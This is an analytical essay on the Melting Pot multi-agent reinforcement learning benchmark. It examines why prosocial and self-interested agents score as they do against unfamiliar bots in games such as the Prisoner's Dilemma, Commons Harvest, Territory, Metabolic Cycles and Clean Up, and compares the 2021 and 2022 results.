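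The removal rule probably explains part of it. A defector always beats a cooperator and stays on the map, so it can in principle meet all seven bots in every round. When two pure cooperators tie, the one that fired stays, so a cooperator's earnings among other cooperators depend mostly on how quickly it fires. A cooperator that always fired first could also meet all seven bots in every round and earn 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 in an episode. If a bot always hit it first, it would have one encounter per round and earn 12.

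Firing first doesn't help if the partner is slightly less cooperative. The less cooperative player earns more in Chicken and Stag Hunt too, not only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of cooperative items that players A and B carry, then

$$r_A - r_B = K\,(b - a)$$

where $K$ is 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 in Chicken and 2 in Stag Hunt. Take a Stag Hunt player with five stag items and one hare item, who meets a player with only stag items. The impure player gets 3.67 and stays, and the pure one gets 3.33 and leaves. A bot that picks up an occasional wrong item would beat a perfect cooperator every time.

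This could matter in Stag Hunt scenario 0, where playing stag with the stag bots gives the highest reward per encounter. The prosocial agents should have done well there, but prosocial A3C earned 20.9 and self-interested A3C earned 34.2. In the 2022 results of Agapiou and colleagues, where both players leave after an encounter, prosocial agents did best in both games, although other things had also changed.

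Still, the removal rule can't be the whole explanation. Even a cooperator that lost every encounter should have earned about 12 among pure cooperators, but prosocial A3C earned 5.7. It must often have gone a whole round without an encounter that gave it any reward.

A shortage of green items could explain the difference, but only if the bots collected them faster or took more of them than the agents' usual partners. Agapiou and colleagues report that green items often run out in the 2022 version when many players collect them at once, which makes it hard to score well by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues mention a similar risk for stag items. But eight prosocial agents also compete for green items in self-play, and they earned about 20 each.

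Finally, prosocial agents may lack initiative. Every encounter between two cooperators adds 6 / 8 = 0.75 to the training reward of each of the eight agents, including the six that took no part. An agent therefore has little reason to hurry to a partner if another agent will get there.

In the universalization scenario, where all eight players are copies of one agent, prosocial A3C earned 19.1 and prosocial OPRE 21.9, almost as much as in self-play. If many of the agents had only waited for others to fire, groups of their copies would have earned much less, so the agents can start encounters, at least with partners who move as they do.

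But the prosocial agents seem to have started very few encounters with the bots. As a lone visitor, prosocial A3C earned 3.8 more than the random agent in scenario 0 and 3.7 more in scenarios 4 and 5. Each difference amounts to only about one extra encounter per episode. The bots seem to have approached the prosocial agent more often in the scenarios where they approached the random agent more often.

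I think the most likely explanation is that these agents had learned to cooperate at the pace, and perhaps in the places, that suited their training partners, and that the bots played differently. A log of who fired at whom, and when, would test this directly.

### Where cooperation carries over

In Prisoner's Dilemma scenario 1, two cooperating bots join six focal agents. Each algorithm was trained only once, but all three prosocial versions earned more than the exploiters, which earned 11.5. Prosocial A3C earned 13.7, prosocial OPRE 11.9 and prosocial V-MPO 13.8. Self-interested A3C earned 10.7.

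Six defectors have to share two cooperators here, whereas the lone defector in scenario 0 had seven to itself. In each round, the two bots can give the focal group 4 points each before they go out, or 8 in total. The other five encounters are between focal defectors, who get 1 point each, or 10 in total. That makes 18 points for six players, or 3 each, and about 12 each over four rounds. The self-interested agents and the exploiters got close to this limit. Even perfect exploitation of the bots would have earned them little, because most of their encounters were with each other.

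Six cooperators playing with two cooperating bots could earn about 21 each, so the prosocial agents did well only by comparison. When two cooperating bots replaced two cooperating agents, prosocial A3C lost almost a third of its self-play return and prosocial OPRE lost nearly half. Exploitation can't explain these losses, since everybody on the map was cooperating. If the bots were quicker to fire, or carried a few red items, they would have stayed on the map longer and taken part in more than their share of the encounters.

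### Commons Harvest: Open

In Commons Harvest: Open, 16 players share an orchard where apples grow back only if players leave other apples nearby. Players can gain a lot by holding back, but a few strangers can easily destroy that gain.

| Test | Random | Exploiter | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 30.0 | n/a | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 65.7 |
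| 0: two greedy visitors | 10.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| 1: six greedy visitors | 2.3 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

In self-play, sixteen self-interested A3C agents collected about 258 apples in total, sixteen random agents 480, and sixteen prosocial V-MPO agents 1,051.

A small patch of four apples, with no others nearby, shows why. If the players always leave three, the fourth grows back after 40 steps on average, so the patch could supply about 25 apples in an episode. A greedy player can eat all four within a few steps, and then nothing grows there again. That player gets 4 apples, but the group as a whole gets about 20 fewer.

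Shared reward encourages restraint because each agent loses when the group does, but it doesn't protect the patch from players who don't share the reward. The bots in these scenarios harvest unsustainably and often shoot. Two bots among sixteen players cut the prosocial agents' returns by 63% to 68%, and six cut them by 80% to 89%.

Leibo and colleagues say that the focal agents should harvest sustainably and shoot the visitors whenever they come too close to a patch. The prosocial agents evidently couldn't do this well enough. This is unsurprising, since none of their training partners had a reason to strip the orchard and nobody needed to guard it. The exploitation explanation fits well here, because the agents left apples to regrow and the visitors presumably ate them.

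With two greedy visitors among the sixteen players, the prosocial agents still did at least as well as the self-interested ones. With six, they did worse, so restraint without enforcement becomes a disadvantage somewhere between two and six greedy players.

The self-interested agents' returns hardly changed between the three tests because the agents did not cooperate with each other to begin with, and the strangers treated them the same way. The stable returns are therefore not evidence that the agents are robust to strangers.

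### Bad neighbours and good partners

A related game, *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, gives the opposite result. Its apples are in rooms with two entrances, so it takes two players to defend a room. To test whether agents can work with an unfamiliar partner, the designers trained "good partner" bots that guard an entrance and collect apples only from their own half of the room. They penalized the bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle.

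Two of the scenarios have four focal agents and twelve bots. The bots are all good partners in one scenario, and they over-harvest and shoot frequently in the other.

| Agent | Self-play | With 12 good partners | With 12 aggressive bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 19.5 | 17.3 | 71.6 |
| Prosocial A3C | 20.1 | 0.9 | 21.8 |
| OPRE | 19.0 | 17.5 | 71.5 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 39.5 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| V-MPO | 21.1 | 35.1 | 102.4 |
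| Prosocial V-MPO | 45.3 | 4.6 | 52.6 |
| Exploiter | n/a | 44.0 | 224.4 |

Prosocial agents earned almost nothing among the good partners, but slightly more among the aggressive bots than in self-play. This suggests that exploitation was not their main problem, because it should have made them do worst among the aggressive bots.

The good partners may have guarded their rooms too well, since bots that hold a room's entrances will keep out a newcomer who doesn't push in. The aggressive bots apparently left many apples uneaten, since every type of agent earned more with them, and the exploiters earned 224.4. Shared reward could also weaken an agent's motive to claim a place in a room, because in training it earned as much from an apple another agent ate as from one it ate itself. The returns can't confirm these explanations, but they show that the strangers' cooperativeness is a poor predictor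 of how well prosocial agents will do with them.

### Does the score reward exploitation?

In Prisoner's Dilemma scenario 0, a visitor scores well by exploiting seven cooperators, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a rational visitor's objective. An agent that cooperates with the bots will score lower, even if it cooperates perfectly. We might therefore object that prosocial agents "fail" this test mainly because it measures the wrong thing.

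The focal per-capita return excludes the bots' returns, so it can rise even when the group's total falls. With about 28 encounters in an episode, eight equally active cooperators earn 28 × 6 = 168 points in total, or 21 each. If a defector replaces one of them and takes part in 14 of the encounters, which is roughly what the exploiter's return implies, it earns 14 × 4 = 56. The seven bots earn nothing from those encounters and 14 × 6 = 84 from the rest, or 12 each. The group's total falls from 168 to 140 and the bots lose almost half their points, but the focal score rises from 21 to 56.

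Scenarios 4 and 5 might seem to correct for this, because their bots retaliate. In practice they hardly discouraged defection. Bots that tolerate one defection and retaliate after the next allow a visitor two profitable defections each, which is worth 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 points. Bots that retaliate immediately allow one each, worth 28. Self-interested A3C earned 52.3 and 32.9 in these scenarios, close to those amounts, and the exploiters earned 60.8 and 36.8. (The match is only rough, because bots that have started to retaliate defect on everyone and so provoke each other.)

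Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best strategy is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect. A cooperator no quicker than the bots would earn only about 21 this way, plus whatever it gained at the end. Under the 2021 rules, defecting from the start earned more, even against the bots meant to punish defection.

The bots' own returns also support the objection. In an appendix, Leibo and colleagues report the background population's average return, rescaled from 0 to 1 like the focal scores. They left out zero-sum games and resident scenarios, which have few bots. On average, the bots earned more when playing with the prosocial version of each algorithm than with the self-interested version.

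The Melting Pot paper calls this result unsurprising, since the prosocial agents had trained to increase other players' rewards, but it shows that some of that training carried over to strangers. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task properly and so made poor partners for anyone.

Leibo and colleagues also measured how evenly the bots shared their income:

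$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^+}$$

Here $m$ is the number of bots and $r_i^+$ is bot $i$'s return, with negative returns counted as zero. $Q$ is 1 if all the bots earn the same and falls to $1/m$ if one bot gets everything. The prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' incomes less equal. In Chicken, however, the bots earned far more with prosocial agents but their incomes were less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial player to take advantage of. For example, if four bots go from 10 points each to 15, 15, 15 and 40, they all earn more, but $Q$ drops from 1 to 0.78.

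The focal return is the main measure because Leibo and colleagues wanted one clear number that would expose unsolved problems and allow comparisons between algorithms. Agapiou and colleagues add that many reasonable alternatives don't work across the whole suite. For instance, the total return of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game, however well the focal agents play.

This is a good reason not to use total return as the only measure for every game, but a weaker reason to judge cooperation by focal return alone, because only four of the 21 games in the 2021 release are zero-sum. In the other 17, researchers can report the bots' returns next to the focal score with little extra work, since the same test episodes produce both.

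Later evidence from the 2023 contest suggests that the problem isn't limited to these baselines. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, a paper that Leibo co-authored, asked which abilities lay behind the entries' scores on 51 test scenarios. The contest organizers had labeled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the 16 labels and fitted a statistical model to each entry:

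$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right]$$

$\Lambda_i$ is the expected score in test $i$, from 0 to 1. The label $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the test has demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. The model estimates $\theta_j$, the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$, its "base chance" of doing well where a demand is absent. An entry with $\rho = 0.95$ has an expected score of 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a test with none of the seven demands. If reciprocity is the only demand and the entry's ability there is 0.5, the expected score falls to 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37.

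The top entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios that weren't labelled as requiring social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage where cooperation didn't help.

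However, the model infers the abilities from the focal scores themselves, a limitation that matters for the objection. A high estimate for reciprocity means that an entry scored well in the tests labeled as needing reciprocity, possibly by exploiting the bots. Some labels also apply to only a few scenarios, and the model doesn't account for differences between games. The analysis is decent evidence that a high average score can hide where the points came from, but we would still need the strangers' returns to find out whether an agent treats them well.

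## Testing conventions and division of labour learned in training

Agents can also do badly among unfamiliar players who aren't trying to exploit them. A group that trains together may settle on an arbitrary convention, stop practising a skill that nobody needs, or divide the work in a way that depends on particular members. Each of these can lower test returns. The universalization scenario, in which copies of one agent fill every slot, helps distinguish these causes.

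### Conventions

*Rationalizable Coordination in the Matrix* has nearly the same rules as Pure Coordination, but its three colours have different values. When two players who carry only the same colour meet, each gets a reward of 1 for colour A, 2 for B or 3 for C. In both games, the two players in an encounter always get the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

| Test | Focal players | Pure: A3C | Pure: OPRE | Pure: exploiter | Rationalizable: A3C | Rationalizable: OPRE | Rationalizable: exploiter |
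|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | n/a | 12.6 | 12.5 | n/a |
| 0: one bot, colour varies | 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| 1: bots collect A | 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 2: bots collect B | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 3: bots collect C | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 4: four bots, colours vary | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
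| Universalization | 8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | n/a | 12.6 | 10.8 | n/a |

A3C's self-play return of 12.6 in Rationalizable Coordination corresponds to about 4.2 matches at 3 points each. It made a similar number of matches in Pure Coordination, where it scored 4.4 and each match is worth 1 point, so the group had almost certainly settled on C, the 3-point option. When one of these agents joined seven bots that collect B, it scored only 1.3. The exploiter scored 6.4, or about three matches at 2 points each. The A3C agent could have done the same by watching what the bots picked up, but it apparently kept collecting C.

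(The scenario with A bots is harder to interpret. A match on A pays at most 1, so the exploiter's 7.7 would take at least eight encounters, twice as many as it seems to have had in Pure Coordination. Those bots may often have carried more valuable colours too.)

The evidence for a fixed colour is weaker in Pure Coordination. An agent that always collects the same colour should do well with one kind of bot and get almost nothing from the other two. A3C did best with the A bots, but OPRE earned about 1 point with each of the three kinds. Perhaps the OPRE group chose its colour separately in each episode, using cues that the bots didn't follow. OPRE's average was about 30% of the exploiters', roughly what an agent would get by picking one of the three colours at random.

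Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to explain why training produces such habits. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers, and they get 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a lever and score 1 every time, while agents from separate runs match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, agents that train together avoid it because the other nine are worth more, so agents from separate runs average 1/9, or 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can identify in advance.

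Mismatched conventions can have worse consequences than a missed point. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), robots learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right, and robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired.

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game for each agent during training, which stops agents from relying on an arbitrary choice. In the lever game, it leads them to the 0.9 lever. In Pure Coordination, where the colours are interchangeable, it might force agents to watch what their partners collect. It would probably help less in Rationalizable Coordination, because the payoffs already single out C. Hu and colleagues assume that an unfamiliar partner has also been trained to coordinate with strangers. A bot that always chooses B has not been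 trained this way, so a visitor has to notice its choice during the episode and adapt.

Other-play has also had limited success in a harder game. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes cooking agents that learned to signal to each other by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play improved results in most kitchens, but agents still scored far worse with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners.

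A convention lowers an agent's return much less when most of the other players share it. In scenario 0, an A3C agent has six familiar partners and one bot, whose colour matches the agent's a third of the time. If the agent meets them at random, the chance of a match is 6/7 + (1/7 × 1/3), or about 90%. The expected returns are then 4.0 in Pure Coordination and 11.4 in Rationalizable Coordination, exactly what A3C earned.

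In scenario 4, with three familiar partners and four bots, the same calculation gives a 62% chance of a match and predicts scores of 2.7 and 7.8. A3C scored 3.6 and 10.4, so its agents may have been choosing their partners. Leibo and colleagues recommend this strategy, but because all the players look alike, an agent has to watch what each one collects. The agents seem to have been better at finding partners who shared their convention than at adopting a different one.

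The universalization test doesn't detect this problem because copies of one agent share its convention. A3C earned 12.6 with its copies, the same as in self-play.

### Peaceful partition

In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms. A claimed wall becomes active after 100 steps and then gives an average reward of 0.01 per step, so a player who claims a wall at the start and keeps it earns about 9 points from it. A3C's self-play return of 236.3 is equivalent to holding about 26 walls for the whole episode.

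Peace is valuable because the damage from fighting is permanent. Two shots destroy a wall and open a way into the room. A player that gets shot is out for the rest of the episode, and its walls become unclaimed.

| Test | Focal players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 9 | 236.3 | 220.3 | 54.4 | 233.3 | n/a | 10.4 |
| 0: one aggressive visitor | 8 | 186.4 | 158.0 | 128.0 | 161.5 | 203.8 | 9.1 |
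| 1: alone among aggressors | 1 | 27.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 273.4 | 1.8 |
| Universalization | 9 | 230.2 | 192.6 | 56.0 | 220.6 | n/a | 10.2 |

One aggressive visitor reduced the returns of eight A3C agents by about 50 points each, or 400 in total, which is a little less than two of them would normally earn together in an episode. The lone A3C agent among eight aggressors earned 27.3. An agent with 26 walls would earn about that much if another agent shot it around step 200, although holding three walls to the end could produce the same return.

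The bots attack in this game, and the A3C agents seem to lack a defence. Excessive generosity isn't the problem, because each agent trained on its own reward and gives up nothing for its neighbours by staying in its room. If all the agents in the training group stay in their own rooms, defending a room brings no reward, and an agent may lose the skill as its network goes on learning from peaceful episodes. Leibo and colleagues designed the scenario to expose agents that had forgotten how to defend themselves.

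The exploiter earned more among the aggressors than A3C agents earned when at peace, which is possible because the aggressors also fight each other. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a visitor should often wait for a battle to end and then take over the losers' territory.

Prosocial V-MPO had the same weakness as A3C, with 233.3 in self-play and 4.3 among the aggressors. Self-interested V-MPO is a different case. Its self-play return was only 54.4, so it probably never learned to keep the peace. (Its agents earned more when an aggressive visitor replaced one of them, which is hard to explain and may be a quirk of a single training run.)

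Universalization doesn't reveal a missing defence either. Nine copies of a peaceful agent leave each other alone, and A3C earned 230.2 in that test.

### Division of labour

In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions going. Both cycles produce food, which earns reward, and both need energy, which gradually dissipates. Players can make new energy only by bringing together side products from the two cycles, so a group that keeps just one cycle going eventually runs out of energy.

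| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 82.3 | 237.9 | 185.6 | n/a | 0.3 |
| 0: half the players are bots that run cycle A | 62.5 | 165.7 | 118.0 | 206.1 | 0.6 |
| 1: half the players are bots that run cycle B | 31.1 | 139.1 | 96.0 | 162.3 | 0.6 |
| 2: one bot joins the focal agents | 55.9 | 177.6 | 122.7 | 153.8 | 0.4 |
| 3: focal agents visit a group of bots | 69.8 | 138.6 | 148.2 | 156.4 | 3.1 |
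| Universalization | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 | n/a | 0.3 |

OPRE earned 237.9 in self-play and between 139 and 178 with the bots, and it beat the exploiter in scenario 2. But when copies of one OPRE agent filled every slot, they earned only 1.5. Without this last result, the scores might suggest that OPRE had learned the game well and generalized reasonably well.

The test includes no unfamiliar partners, so they can't explain this drop. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some agents had learned specialized policies that depend on others behaving in a particular way. For example, if an agent only runs cycle A, a group made up only of its copies will never run cycle B and will use up the energy.

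The problem probably affected every agent OPRE trained, so that none could do the whole job with copies of itself. The 1.5 is an average over groups, each made up of copies of a different agent. If OPRE trained eight agents, the number of players in the 2022 version of this game, then no agent could have averaged more than 12 with its copies, even if the other seven earned nothing with theirs.

Another possible explanation is that each agent knows both jobs, but identical agents all go for the same one at the same time. The returns can't rule this out. Under either explanation, the agents can't divide up the work unless their partners differ from them in the right way.

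The weakness may not have shown in the other tests because of the bots. The designers trained each bot to run one of the cycles, but also rewarded it for making new energy. A bot could therefore do a crucial job that no agent in the focal group was doing.

Fixed specialists also suffer because the tests draw focal players independently. As Agapiou and colleagues explain, one agent can fill several slots while others are absent. If a share $p$ of the trained agents can do a job, the chance that $k$ independent draws include none of them is

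$$P(\text{job missing}) = (1-p)^k$$

For a group of eight trained agents, this gives:

| Agents that can do the job | Job missing with four focal players | Job missing with seven focal players | Job missing with copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 59% | 39% | 88% |
| 2 of 8 | 32% | 13% | 75% |
| 4 of 8 | 6% | 1% | 50% |

If half of the group specialises in each of the two cycles, independent draws will usually include both kinds of specialist, which may be why OPRE did fairly well in scenario 2. In universalization, the first agent drawn fills every position, so if a game needs two jobs and no agent can do both, one job will always be left undone.

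Leibo and colleagues recommend having several agents that can do each essential job, though they don't object to division of labour as such. Fixed roles can be more efficient, so someone who can always field the same team might reasonably prefer them, but Melting Pot's tests assume that nobody can guarantee which agents will take part.

### Clean Up

Clean Up combines a division of labour with a conflict of interest. Players can clean the river only from close range, so whoever cleans it has to leave the orchard, and the other players can eat the apples that grow as a result.

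In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced a five-player version and tested whether it was a social dilemma. They removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. Groups in which everybody cooperated earned more than groups in which nobody did, but once enough others were cleaning, a player earned more by not cleaning. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same pattern among human players.

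In Melting Pot's seven-player version, the self-interested agents earned nothing in self-play.

| Test | Focal players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Prosocial OPRE | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 72.8 | 188.6 | n/a | 0.1 |
| 0: bots clean | 3 | 91.5 | 330.6 | 280.5 | 380.3 | 290.7 | 354.5 | 722.6 | 69.1 |
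| 1: bots never clean | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 18.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2: bots take turns, cleaning first | 3 | 39.2 | 181.3 | 137.7 | 156.8 | 122.5 | 185.1 | 385.9 | 32.3 |
| 3: bots take turns, eating first | 3 | 28.8 | 126.0 | 93.9 | 113.6 | 90.1 | 159.3 | 225.6 | 23.8 |
| 4: one bot cleans if another player does | 6 | 35.7 | 76.8 | 65.8 | 144.9 | 124.9 | 250.5 | 160.3 | 29.0 |
| 5: two bots clean if two others do | 5 | 53.5 | 134.4 | 81.8 | 194.4 | 150.6 | 271.7 | 256.1 | 42.0 |
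| 6: one bot cleans if two others do | 6 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 114.6 | 93.2 | 224.7 | 126.1 | 18.4 |
| Universalization | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 20.9 | 16.7 | 13.5 | n/a | 0.0 |

A selfish agent has little reason to clean the river, because the other players can eat most of the apples that grow and it usually can't clean the river by itself. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that pollution in the default game increases faster than one agent can remove it. An agent that tries cleaning alone will therefore see little benefit, even for the group.

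Sharing reward solves the first problem. Willis and colleagues describe it as an exchange in which each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Self-interested training corresponds to $s = 1$ and Melting Pot's prosocial training to $s = 1/n$. Suppose an agent gives up 10 apples to clean, and the other six pick 30 more as a result. With $s = 1$, it loses 10. With $s = 1/7$, it loses 10/7 (about 1.4) from its own apples and gains 30/7 (about 4.3) from the others'. Cleaning is worthwhile in this example for any $s$ below 1/3, so an agent could keep more than its equal share and still have a reason to clean.

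Other experiments suggest that the group's reward matters here. In a four-player version, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found that methods relying heavily on individual reward failed to learn. But Hughes and colleagues warn that simply optimizing group reward is ineffective because it produces lazy agents. Results with group reward varied widely in the 2021 Melting Pot tests, where prosocial V-MPO earned five times as much in self-play as prosocial A3C, so the incentive to clean wasn't enough by itself.

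Prosocial V-MPO also beat the exploiters in scenarios 1, 4, 5 and 6, where selfish exploiters had too little reason to clean. In scenario 1, however, its return was only 28.4, 85% lower than in self-play. The three bots ate apples without cleaning, which may explain the drop, but the independent draws may also have left out some of the cleaners. If two of the seven trained agents did the cleaning, four draws would include fewer than two cleaners 68% of the time. The bots' returns would help distinguish these explanations, since high returns would mean that some agents had kept the river clean.

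In scenarios 4 to 6, the bots did some of the cleaning, and even random agents earned 18 to 42 apples each, compared with 0.1 in self-play. The bots evidently needed little prompting to start cleaning, but prosocial V-MPO agents still earned far more than the self-interested agents did alongside the same bots.

Prosocial V-MPO's return fell from 188.6 in self-play to 13.5 in universalization. The second figure is an average over seven trained agents, so no agent's copies could have averaged more than about 95, half the self-play return. Copies of an agent that only cleans would do as badly as copies of one that only eats, because they wouldn't eat the apples. The published average doesn't show how many agents of each kind there were.

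### Balancing self-interest and prosociality

According to Leibo and colleagues, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. That is true in self-play, but among the bots that clean, self-interested OPRE earned 330.6 and random agents earned 69.1. OPRE had evidently learned to collect apples, though it never learned to make them grow. Seven random agents pick less than one apple per episode between them, but over a million episodes this may have been enough for OPRE to learn that apples are worth eating.

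Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality depending on the situation to do well on Melting Pot, and Agapiou and colleagues repeat this in 2022. OPRE's results fit this conclusion well. Its self-interested version earned more in scenarios 0, 2 and 3, where the bots clean at least part of the time whatever the visitors do. Its prosocial version earned more in scenarios 1, 4, 5 and 6, where the focal agents have to clean or get the bots to start cleaning. The pattern doesn't hold for A3C or V-MPO, whose prosocial versions did better in all seven scenarios.

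Clean Up is better evidence that agents need flexible roles than that they sometimes need to be selfish. Agapiou and colleagues point out that when the bots do all the cleaning, eating is best for the group as well as for the visitor. A fully prosocial agent that noticed this would eat. Prosocial V-MPO earned half as much as the exploiters in that scenario, perhaps because some of its agents kept cleaning. The case for selfishness comes mainly from games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a visitor can score more by making the group worse off.

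Choosing the right role is still hard for much more capable systems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in a variant of Clean Up over repeated trials. The models cleaned at first, but after successful trials some decided to rely on others, and fewer and fewer agents cleaned. Relying on others to clean is the right choice among Melting Pot's altruistic bots, but it is a mistake when every other agent may decide to do the same.

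### From symptom to cause

The table lists the patterns in these four games with their likely causes. The returns alone can't prove a cause, so the last column gives a test that would help confirm each one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good self-play and universalization scores, but a low score among bots with a different habit | Fixed convention | A3C in Rationalizable Coordination | Record whether the agent's choices change with its partners' |
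| Good self-play and universalization scores, but a very low score among hostile bots | Defence never learned, or forgotten | A3C in Territory: Rooms | Stage an attack on agents saved at different points in training |
| Good self-play score and fair scores with bots, but almost nothing in universalization | Fixed division of labour | OPRE in Metabolic Cycles | Test copies of each agent separately and record which jobs they do |
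| Nothing in self-play, but well above random when bots do the unpaid work | Agents learned to use the shared resource but not to maintain it | OPRE in Clean Up | Count how often the agents clean |
| Above the exploiter when the group needs cleaners, but far below it when bots do the cleaning | Roles that don't adjust to what others are doing | Prosocial V-MPO in Clean Up | Add or remove cleaners during an episode and see whether the agents switch jobs |

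## Repeating the experiment: what held and what changed in the 2022 results

In 2021, A3C had the lowest average score of the three self-interested agents. In 2022, under its new name ACB, it had the highest, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues used the same three algorithms, amount of training and kind of test, so we can treat their results as a partial repeat of the 2021 experiment. The games, some of the rules, the bots, the hardware and the settings had changed.

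Because of these changes, we can compare only the order of the agents and the broad patterns, such as which games no agent learned and where shared reward helped. Raw returns aren't comparable even where a game kept its name. In Running with Scissors, for example, the reward for a clean win was 1 in 2021 and 10 in 2022. Normalized scores aren't comparable either, because they depend on which agents are in the comparison, and the 2022 comparison had new exploiters and no prosocial V-MPO.

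The 2022 report also has more than one version. An early version compared only ACB and OPRE and lacked some results, and a later one added V-MPO. It's worth checking which version a 2022 ranking comes from before quoting it.

### The new ranking

The main change is that ACB went from last to first. V-MPO was ahead of OPRE in both years.

Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that PopArt, the reward rescaling that only V-MPO had in 2021, caused the difference in results. This is plausible because reward sizes vary widely between games. In King of the Hill, a team that always holds the hill earns 1 per step, which has a discounted value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. In the 2021 two-player Running with Scissors, an entire episode was worth less than 1. A3C used the same entropy bonus for both games.

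V-MPO ranked first in 2021, and most of its lead over A3C also came from King of the Hill. V-MPO's average normalized score in that game was 1.00, and A3C's was about 0.1. If A3C had matched V-MPO there, its average over the 21 games would have risen by 0.9 / 21, or about 0.04, from 0.46 to 0.50, compared with V-MPO's 0.51.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. The 2022 exploiters for King of the Hill were ACB agents with PopArt, and in three scenarios they still did no better than random. The exploiters had trained against strong bots from the start, so ACB may have learned more in self-play, but PopArt clearly didn't make the game easy for ACB.

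The larger suite could have changed the ranking even if the agents had stayed the same. In 2021, the two paintball games (King of the Hill and Capture the Flag) and the two versions of Running with Scissors made up 4 of 21 games, or 19%. The 2022 suite added a third version of Running with Scissors, but these games made up only 5 of the 49 for which Agapiou and colleagues plot results, or 10%. If every game counts equally, a lead of 0.9 in King of the Hill adds 0.04 to an agent's lead in the 2021 average and less than 0.02 in 2022. V-MPO may have lost first place partly because King of the Hill, its best game, counted for less.

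### Why OPRE came last

PopArt alone would predict a different order. OPRE gained PopArt in 2022 and V-MPO already had it, so OPRE should have caught up with V-MPO or overtaken it. Agapiou and colleagues suggest four reasons why OPRE did worse than ACB:

- PopArt may have helped ACB more than OPRE.
- The new scenarios may be harder for OPRE.
- The new computing set-up may have affected the two algorithms differently.
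- OPRE's critic averages its information about all the co-players, which probably hurts it in games with many players.

The second reason seems less plausible than it first appears. Many of the new bots do change their behaviour during an episode. In three of the nine scenarios for the eight-player Rationalizable Coordination, all seven bots start with one colour and later switch to another, so an agent that has correctly identified its partners then has to adapt. But this should be hard for ACB too. In two-player Running with Scissors, the OPRE exploiter did well against opponents that switch, where ACB exploiters had failed, so OPRE can evidently learn to handle such opponents if it trains with them.

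The computing set-up is harder to assess because several settings changed with it. In 2022 the learner worked with sequences of 100 steps, using 256 sequences per update for ACB and 96 for OPRE. If it used each step once, a billion steps would give an ACB agent about 39,000 updates and an OPRE agent about 104,000, with each OPRE update based on less data. OPRE's learning rate was also twice ACB's. Any of these differences could affect the scores, and none of them has to do with OPRE's main idea of learning a set of responses to different opponents.

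If averaging is the problem, OPRE should compare better with ACB in two-player games, where there is only one co-player and averaging loses no information. This can be checked on seven of the "in the Matrix" games, which have both eight-player and two-player versions in the 2022 suite. The OPRE exploiter's success fits the prediction, but it is a single case, and that agent had trained with the test bots.

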